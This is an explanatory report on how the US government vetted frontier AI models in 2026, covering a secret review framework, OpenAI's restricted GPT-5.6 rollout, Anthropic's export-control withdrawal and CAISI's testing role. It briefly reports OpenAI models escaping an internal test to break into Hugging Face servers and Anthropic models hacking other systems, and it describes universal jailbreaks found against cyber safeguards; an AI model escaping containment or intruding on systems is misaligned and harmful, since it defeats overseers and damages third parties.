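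The exclusion of open-weight models is also new, since the order refers to AI models in general. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exclusion, and Axios adds that the framework expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. The exemption is consistent with Trump's AI Action Plan, which had encouraged companies to release such models. It is hard to defend as a safety measure, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

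Nvidia, which favours open models, had staff at the meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing suggests that Nvidia may have obtained the exemption, but does not show that it did.

The framework is stricter about how the government handles models. During the 30 days, only a limited number of government employees may use a model, and they must keep it in a high-security environment and log who has access. Officials from several offices will take part in each review, according to Axios, so no single agency is in charge.

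At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to the one they would release. Testing a near-final version is more accurate, because a developer can change a model's behaviour a great deal in its last weeks of training, but it leaves less time to fix any problems found. In the invented case, Larch would need to have Heron almost ready by 30 January, a month before any partner could use it.

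### Attempts to get the framework published

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It requested the text, the names of the participants, the terms on which they take part and the legal authority for the scheme, but not the classified benchmark. When it had received nothing by 1 September, it sued ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

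OSTP soon handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, published some of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). He could learn little from them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US Chief Technology Officer, had taken part in the discussions. This at least confirms that the science office was involved in practice, not just formally.

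The government and Protect Democracy then reached an agreement in September. But by early November, ONCD had written to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

### Criticisms and replies

The administration argues that it can have both speed and security by working with companies. The White House fact sheet contrasts this with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and describes the aim as getting "the best and safest tech" into use quickly against any threat. A voluntary scheme was also practical because officials could set it up in 60 days without waiting for Congress, and the companies that mattered most took part.

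Some critics say a voluntary process is not enough. The Next Web, a technology news site, noted that developers can opt out if they are racing to ship a product or think a review would hurt them commercially. It contrasted the order with the European Union's AI Act, which has mandatory requirements and penalties. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily", and Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", as California Insider reported.

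The largest American laboratories have agreed to take part, so the danger from opting out is probably greater among other developers. Foreign developers have little reason to volunteer, and many companies with less advanced systems appear likely to fall outside the framework, even though they may soon have models as capable as Mythos.

The order's focus on cyber abilities leaves another gap, because a model could score low on the benchmark and still help someone make a biological weapon. The government does test for such dangers, through CAISI's own agreements with developers, so the gap is in this order and not in federal testing as a whole.

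A harder problem is that a model can cause damage before anyone submits it for review. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had hacked into other systems three times, according to Forlini. A review shortly before partner release would come too late to prevent such an accident.

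Axios found in September that the final framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, concluded from the leaked details that the framework leaves out many of the core concerns about AI safety. Protect Democracy, more cautiously, says that outside researchers working on the problem cannot tell whether the government tests for it. In response to Axios, a White House official said only that the administration "continues to work with industry stakeholders" on putting the framework into effect.

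The secrecy has drawn objections from left and right. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the big companies, which have seen the rules, over open-source developers, whom the White House largely left out of the preview. A start-up building its first frontier model cannot plan for a review without knowing what it involves.

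Protect Democracy adds that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that a company refused trusted-partner status cannot find out why. In August it was also unclear whether any allied government could be a trusted partner. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, was still asking whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

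The administration has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, but that reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model, the confidentiality terms or the criteria for choosing partners, because publishing those would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. The only separate justification officials have offered for withholding them is that the order does not require publication.

Other critics think the scheme is too strong. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes it as "voluntary in form" but notes how much lasting machinery it creates, and Cooksey reports that the industry generally fears it will become mandatory. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this has already happened. It says no company could treat a government request as optional after the Commerce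 Department's action against Anthropic, and cites OpenAI's agreement two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6 as evidence.

The think tank also worries about favouritism. Officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back a company's model while letting through one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, and the think tank has no evidence that either has happened, but they show how much depends on trusting officials while the criteria are secret. The administration's answer is the statement in its fact sheet that it is "not in the business of picking winners and losers", together with the clause that rules out licensing.

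The scheme can be close to compulsory for a few companies and irrelevant to many others, so critics who call it a licensing system and critics who say companies are free to ignore it may both have a point. A large American developer with a closed model has a lot to lose from a dispute with the Commerce Department, whereas a company that releases open-weight models is exempt from the start.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to write that power into law, with mandatory disclosure, a right for companies to go to court, and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

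## What happened when the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6?

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 in June 2026, soon after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Agencies had not yet finished the voluntary framework the order called for, so officials and the company settled the release terms as they went along. OpenAI first gave the model to about 20 organisations whose names it had shared with the government, then released it to everyone else 13 days later, on 9 July.

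OpenAI publicly confirmed that the government had asked for a limited release. Most other details come from what its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff and from unnamed sources, according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

### A month of previews

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that by late June OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, including at Altman's meetings with the White House in early June. A source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline under the Commerce Department's order of 12 June. The order therefore cannot be why OpenAI started cooperating, though it may have affected what the company later agreed to.

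People outside the government were also using the model. Four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards. Some software developers apparently had it even earlier. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes Pietro Schirano, who runs MagicPath AI, as saying he had tested it "for months". Theo Browne of the chatbot company T3 Chat wrote about losing access. He did not say why, but the government's limits are a likely cause.

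### What officials asked for

On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group of partners first, at the federal government's request. A person familiar with the meeting told The Information that Altman described this as the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later".

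The Information first reported the request on 25 June. Later that day, a source told Axios that it had come from ONCD and OSTP. The press reports do not separate OSTP's part from ONCD's or name the officials who made the request. ONCD had led the early discussions about the executive order, so it may have led this request too.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick separately discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, according to Axios. Tom's Hardware gives a harsher account, in which Lutnick called Altman to warn him not to release the model publicly without the agencies' approval, even though OpenAI had already agreed to the delay.

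The White House offices asked OpenAI to limit who got the model first, while Lutnick wanted the government to approve it before public release. Technology executives complained that conflicting directives from the White House and the Commerce Department had made the rules unpredictable, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026).

An unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for such powerful models. The source denied that the administration was suddenly taking a stricter approach.

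### The limited preview

OpenAI opened the preview on Friday 26 June. Its public account is vaguer than what staff and reporters heard:

| Point | What the company published | What staff heard or unnamed sources said |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The US government | ONCD and OSTP; Lutnick separately wanted approval from all relevant agencies |
| Who got access | A "small group of trusted partners" | About 20 partners |
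| The government's role | OpenAI had shared the partners' participation with it | It approved access "customer by customer" |
| Why the government asked | No reason given | "Mythos-like" capability; doubts about safeguards |
| When the preview would end | "In the coming weeks" | After a "couple of weeks", if all went well |

The accounts differ mainly on the government's role. Telling officials who the partners are gives them much less control than needing their approval. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company shared names and the government gave feedback. If OpenAI dropped every name that officials objected to, this feedback amounted to a veto. Tom's Hardware describes the customers as "handpicked" by the government, which overstates the government's role if OpenAI proposed the names.

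OpenAI did not name the partners in its announcement. They could access the model through Bedrock, Amazon's AI platform for businesses, among other routes, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI expected to add more companies the following week.

The limits covered Sol and the two cheaper models in the series, Terra and Luna. OpenAI built Luna for speed and low cost, but it rated all three models "High" for cyber capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) notes that this was the first time smaller models in one of its series had received a High rating for any of the severe risks the company tracks.

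### Was GPT-5.6 really comparable to Mythos?

Under OpenAI's rules, a model rated High can remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. To be rated Critical, the next level, a model would have to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI concluded that Sol, Terra and Luna did not reach Critical.

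OpenAI's own results give some support to the comparison with Mythos. ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. Roytburg and Nolan add that Sol appeared to lag slightly behind the newer Mythos 5.

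Comparing Sol with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was already selling, makes the request harder to justify. Irregular, a security company that tested Sol for OpenAI, found it about as good at attacks as GPT-5.5 or slightly better. On a set of long simulated attacks, Sol succeeded 28% of the time, about three percentage points more than GPT-5.5. It also solved 19 of 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products. One flaw let people with read-only access to a widely used database change and delete its data. But GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the flaws.

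Britain's AI Security Institute found a larger difference. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small business networks with weak security, if it already had a way in and someone directed it to attack. It cautioned that its simulated networks were smaller and simpler than real ones. OpenAI included these results in the July system card but not the June one.

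The officials therefore had reasonable grounds to look more closely, but the evidence does not show that GPT-5.6 was far more dangerous than a model already on sale. Their concern about safeguards was better founded. The British institute tested the safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in each one, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as finding flaws and developing attacks.

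### Clearance and general release

While CAISI ran its additional tests, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI said that the government supported a broad launch unless the tests raised concerns. OpenAI also told Roytburg and Nolan that human testers would spend two more weeks attacking the model before the general launch, so the company may not have spent the whole delay waiting for officials.

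A source said on Tuesday 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Late that night, OpenAI announced that the models would launch on Thursday.

Other outlets relied on the same report but disagreed about who had cleared the release. Reuters' *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026) credits the Commerce Department and adds that Reuters could not immediately verify the approval. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, credits the White House. A White House official then denied that anyone had cleared the release, telling Axios that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that any tests or meetings with government experts are voluntary.

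This denial is legally correct but harder to reconcile with Altman's memo, because a government that approves customers one by one is, at least temporarily, deciding the scope of a release.

The episode roughly followed the plan in Trump's order, even though the framework did not exist yet. The government had access to the model for about a month before OpenAI gave it to partners whom officials had helped choose. But CAISI did its extra testing after the partner stage had begun, and the order has no rules for that period.

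### Did the review lead to new safeguards?

Altman told CNBC on 9 July that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) noted that he did not say what the changes were. They could have been new safeguards, or changes to the list of partners or the launch plan. Altman also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive".

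The two system cards offer some evidence. OpenAI published one on the first day of the preview, in June, and the other on the day of general release. The June card already included most of the safeguards, among them a new kind of classifier that monitors activity inside the model as it writes. By then OpenAI had also fixed the strongest universal jailbreak its automated attacks had found, reducing its success rate on test tasks from 10% to zero. CAISI's tests during the preview came too late to have prompted any of this. Officials could have influenced it during the month of earlier previews, but neither they nor OpenAI have said that they did.

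OpenAI's one new claim in July was that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. The comparison is with older models rather than the version previewed in June, so it doesn't show that the review strengthened the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, the system that monitors conversations changed little over those two weeks, catching 81.6% of high-risk cyber cases in June and 80.6% in July. In the July card, OpenAI also mentions an option to retry a prompt on a less capable model, intended for users whose harmless requests are blocked.

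OpenAI credits other testers with specific improvements. It fixed all the problems that the four private organisations found, and worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that the British institute reported. It does not mention CAISI in its account of these outside tests. No safeguard is therefore publicly known to have come from the US government's review, although Altman's remark makes it plausible that some did.

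The British institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, but the general release went ahead. US officials apparently did not require safeguards that expert testers could not break.

### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI agreed to the limits but argued that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default. Altman told staff he wanted a "more sustainable approach" for future releases.

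The most important part of the objection for safety is that the limits keep the model from cyber defenders. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. If so, wide access currently helps defenders more than attackers, and defenders should use it to repair their systems before models get better at attacking. OpenAI warned in the June card that this opportunity "may narrow as offensive capabilities improve", so a delay leaves defenders less time.

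This argument depends on safeguards that keep attackers from gaining as much from the model as defenders do. OpenAI reasons that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one will soon find it too much work. The British institute's findings weaken this reasoning, because an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak. But a preview with 20 partners leaves out nearly all the defenders who could have used the model. Including more hospitals, banks and software maintainers would have met part of OpenAI's objection while keeping the model from the general public.

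Others objected to the precedent. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the president had chosen to win the AI race by being "pro-innovation" and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Dean Ball, another former adviser to the administration, argued instead that the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Published criteria and a right of appeal would address much of Ball's complaint, while Sacks's would apply to any restriction on American models.

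### Was the request voluntary?

OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, and it had reasons to accept the request. It wanted a say in the framework that agencies were still writing, and The Next Web points out that the government's involvement would make it harder to blame OpenAI alone if something went wrong. OpenAI had also restricted a launch before, when it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a specialised model, to security teams it had vetted.

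But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department threaten Anthropic. Lutnick's letter of 12 June warned Anthropic of criminal and civil penalties if it gave foreign nationals access to the two models without a licence, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Lutnick talked to Altman about GPT-5.6 twelve days later.

Anthropic's experience also suggested that informal cooperation offered little protection. A person close to Anthropic said the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval before releasing it on 9 June, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Lutnick's letter came three days later. If this account is right, OpenAI had good reason to want every relevant agency satisfied before it launched, even without a threat.

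OpenAI's stated reason for agreeing was that the limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability", which implies that it thought refusing would delay the wide release further. OpenAI has not said what it thought would happen if it refused, and it did not respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked why it had complied.

The request was legally voluntary, but OpenAI probably did not feel free to refuse it. Accepting meant a delay of about two weeks, while refusing could have led to an order like the one that had taken Anthropic's best models off the market. The evidence that Lutnick threatened OpenAI directly is weaker, because it comes from unnamed sources whose accounts of the conversation differ.

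The government eased its restrictions on Anthropic before OpenAI's preview ended. On 26 June, the day the preview began, it let Anthropic offer Mythos to certain trusted partners again. It lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. For the next eight days, the public could use Fable 5, which had been under a compulsory order, but not GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was holding back at the government's request.

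## Why did Anthropic withdraw two models on a government order?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to the models without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

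Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5, an upgrade to Claude Mythos Preview, is the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders, could use Mythos 5. The order did not affect Anthropic's older models.

### A request, then an order

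The administration seems to have tried persuasion first. An official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said officials had asked the company to fix a weakness in Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Politico also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic neither mentions nor denies such a request in its own statements about the episode.

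Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

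The government was reportedly worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities, after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a weakness. Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the weakness was narrow and exposed no abilities that other public models lacked. It said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

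Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All eight reproduced the most serious result in Amazon's report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that finding, but the Commerce Department has not published a competing finding.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own testers did not think the safeguards were weak overall, though they may still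 have thought that one gap was serious.

### How giving someone access can count as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main export control law for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS administers it through the Export Administration Regulations, which define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. This means a design file can be subject to control as well as a machine.

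Under US export regulations, releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, if an employer in California gives controlled design files to an engineer from India who is on a temporary visa, the regulations treat this as an export to India. If the engineer became a permanent resident of the United States, she would no longer be a foreign person under the rules.

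BIS usually sets licence requirements through published rules, but it can also impose one on a single company by private letter. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and they often come before a public rule. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not need their approval and had not gone through an interagency review.

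Lutnick cited two powers. One allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other allows the department to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

### Where lawyers doubt that the law fits

Almost all of Anthropic's users send prompts to the company's servers over the internet and get answers back, without ever receiving the model's parameters or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a "release" of the model is "a considerable stretch". BIS itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

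The bureau had taken a similar view of cloud software for years. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it lacked that power.

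The department could answer that a model's outputs reveal more than those of ordinary software. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay offers a close parallel that weakens the argument. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

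Another argument, suggested by Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is that if a model writes instructions for building a controlled cyber weapon, those instructions might themselves be controlled technology. This avoids the question of whether the user has received the model. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help someone make.

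The order is also open to doubt because it covered every foreign person, including citizens of close allies, while the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

Four House members, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. In their 18 June letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. They also asked whether it had tested competing models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

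The order has a stronger legal basis where it covers Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom can work with the parameters directly. Giving them that access probably counts as a release of technology, so a court might uphold this part of the order and reject the rest. This part is also the most likely to backfire because, as Rozenshtein notes, some of those employees may be the researchers needed to fix the problem.

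Even if the law covers hosted models, export controls are a crude way to make them safer. They do not stop an American criminal from using a model. Lutnick's order removed Fable 5 from the American market only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. A developer that could do so would be free to keep serving Americans a model with the same weakness. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available. Anthropic could have tried to use that exemption for Fable 5, and it would probably cover open-weight models too.

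### How access returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. The government then eased the restrictions in two steps.

Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Bove puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained under the original order. Allowing only Mythos 5 made some sense if officials were worried about who was using the model, because they could check the listed organisations but not the general public.

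In the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He found that appropriate safeguards were in place but did not say what had changed. He reserved the right to alter the list at any time and to reconsider the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

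The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence, but it said it was still working with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect and block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result of the change, users doing ordinary programming now have harmless requests blocked more often.

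The new classifier was probably a condition of lifting the order in practice, though neither side has published a document that made it one. Anthropic says only that it built the classifier while "working closely with the government". Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This is a clearer case of government pressure changing a model's safeguards than the review of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI never said what it had changed.

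Anthropic also made four commitments to the government, some of which continued work it was already doing:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It will tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

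Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The scale might have narrowed the June dispute, because Anthropic and the administration disagreed mainly about how much the jailbreak added to existing tools. To settle the dispute, both sides would also have had to agree on the score at which a company must withdraw a model.

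### Was it about safety?

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February the company had refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, because those could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated it a "supply-chain risk", and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated on social media, saying that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" (Fortune, 2026). Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

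The courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's designation. A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The district court's ruling concerned what Trump and Hegseth did in February and March, so it is not direct evidence of Lutnick's motives in June.

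Several facts support the official explanation. The complaint came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon. The Commerce Department also lifted its controls within three weeks, while the Pentagon dispute with Anthropic continued.

The feud may still have affected how officials reacted. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's response to the concerns, more than the weakness itself, led to the order (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials who already distrusted the company may have been quicker to see disagreement as recklessness.

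*Transformer*, a newsletter on AI policy, argues instead that the government wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans as well, and used export law because it was the tool available. An official had told Axios that the model should stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. This would explain why the order was so broad and why it lasted only a short time. It fits less well with how the order ended, since both Lutnick and Anthropic connected work on safeguards to the models' return.

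The safety concern was probably genuine, but it alone does not explain why the government needed an immediate worldwide order. The evidence that might explain this, including any CAISI assessment from before 12 June, is not public.

### An order compared with a request

OpenAI could lawfully have refused to limit GPT-5.6, whereas Anthropic, after apparently refusing a request, received an order backed by civil and criminal penalties. The letter allowed Anthropic to apply for licences, but that was of little use for a product it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

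An order to withdraw a model after launch takes it away from people who already use it, whereas a company that delays a launch loses future sales but has few customers who depend on the model. Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes litigation software, said in a lawsuit that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Cyber defenders in allied countries also lost access to Mythos 5.

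Customers also faced a legal risk. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that an internal tool could send requests to a restricted model automatically, so a foreign employee might use the model without anyone having approved it. The law firm advised companies to find every such connection and check which staff could reach it. A request like the one to OpenAI does not put this duty on customers.

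Anthropic told potential investors that the government could take similar action again and that this could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

People can at least challenge an order in court. Legion, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the directive. It argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. That act exempts decisions made under it from the general statute on judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger usually has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. The court had little time to review the order, because the department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

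A request is much harder to challenge than an order, because the company that agrees to it has formally made its own decision. The White House said that the decision about GPT-5.6 was the company's own. A company could claim that officials had coerced it, but it would need evidence of a threat and would have to be willing to sue the government that will review its next model. Customers waiting for an unreleased product would find it even harder to show that officials had taken anything from them.

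The June order has also made later requests harder to refuse. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to take part in Trump's voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that any company that declines now knows his bureau has "tools at our disposal" for restricting its models.

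## Who tests models for the US government, and how independent is the testing?

CAISI and the NSA share the government's testing of frontier AI. When Congress asked who had analysed the risks of Anthropic's models, Kessler pointed to CAISI. The centre has a small budget and has had no permanent head since July 2026. No developer or federal agency is legally required to act on its findings.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

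The Biden administration set up the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In November 2024, the institute founded and chaired TRAINS, a taskforce through which it drew on other agencies for subjects such as nuclear and biological weapons. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories among the first members. The members agreed to lend specialists and equipment for joint tests.

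Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of the centre's name in June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the renamed centre, CAISI, as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The second renaming, to CAISSI in autumn 2026, follows President Trump's preference for the term "Super Intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", as the Associated Press explains in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

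Two people familiar with CAISI said in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden, before its name changed. But its mandate on NIST's website now includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This role gives CAISI some reason to avoid embarrassing the American companies whose models it tests.

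CAISI gets $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is spread over two years. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money by Transformer's count, and more than three times as many staff. CAISI has a strong technical reputation, and its staff in mid-2026 included Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

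### What developers have agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary testing agreements with the centre during the Biden administration. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, the Commerce Department said that government scientists would examine the three companies' unreleased models for cyberattack risks, military misuse and other dangers to national security.

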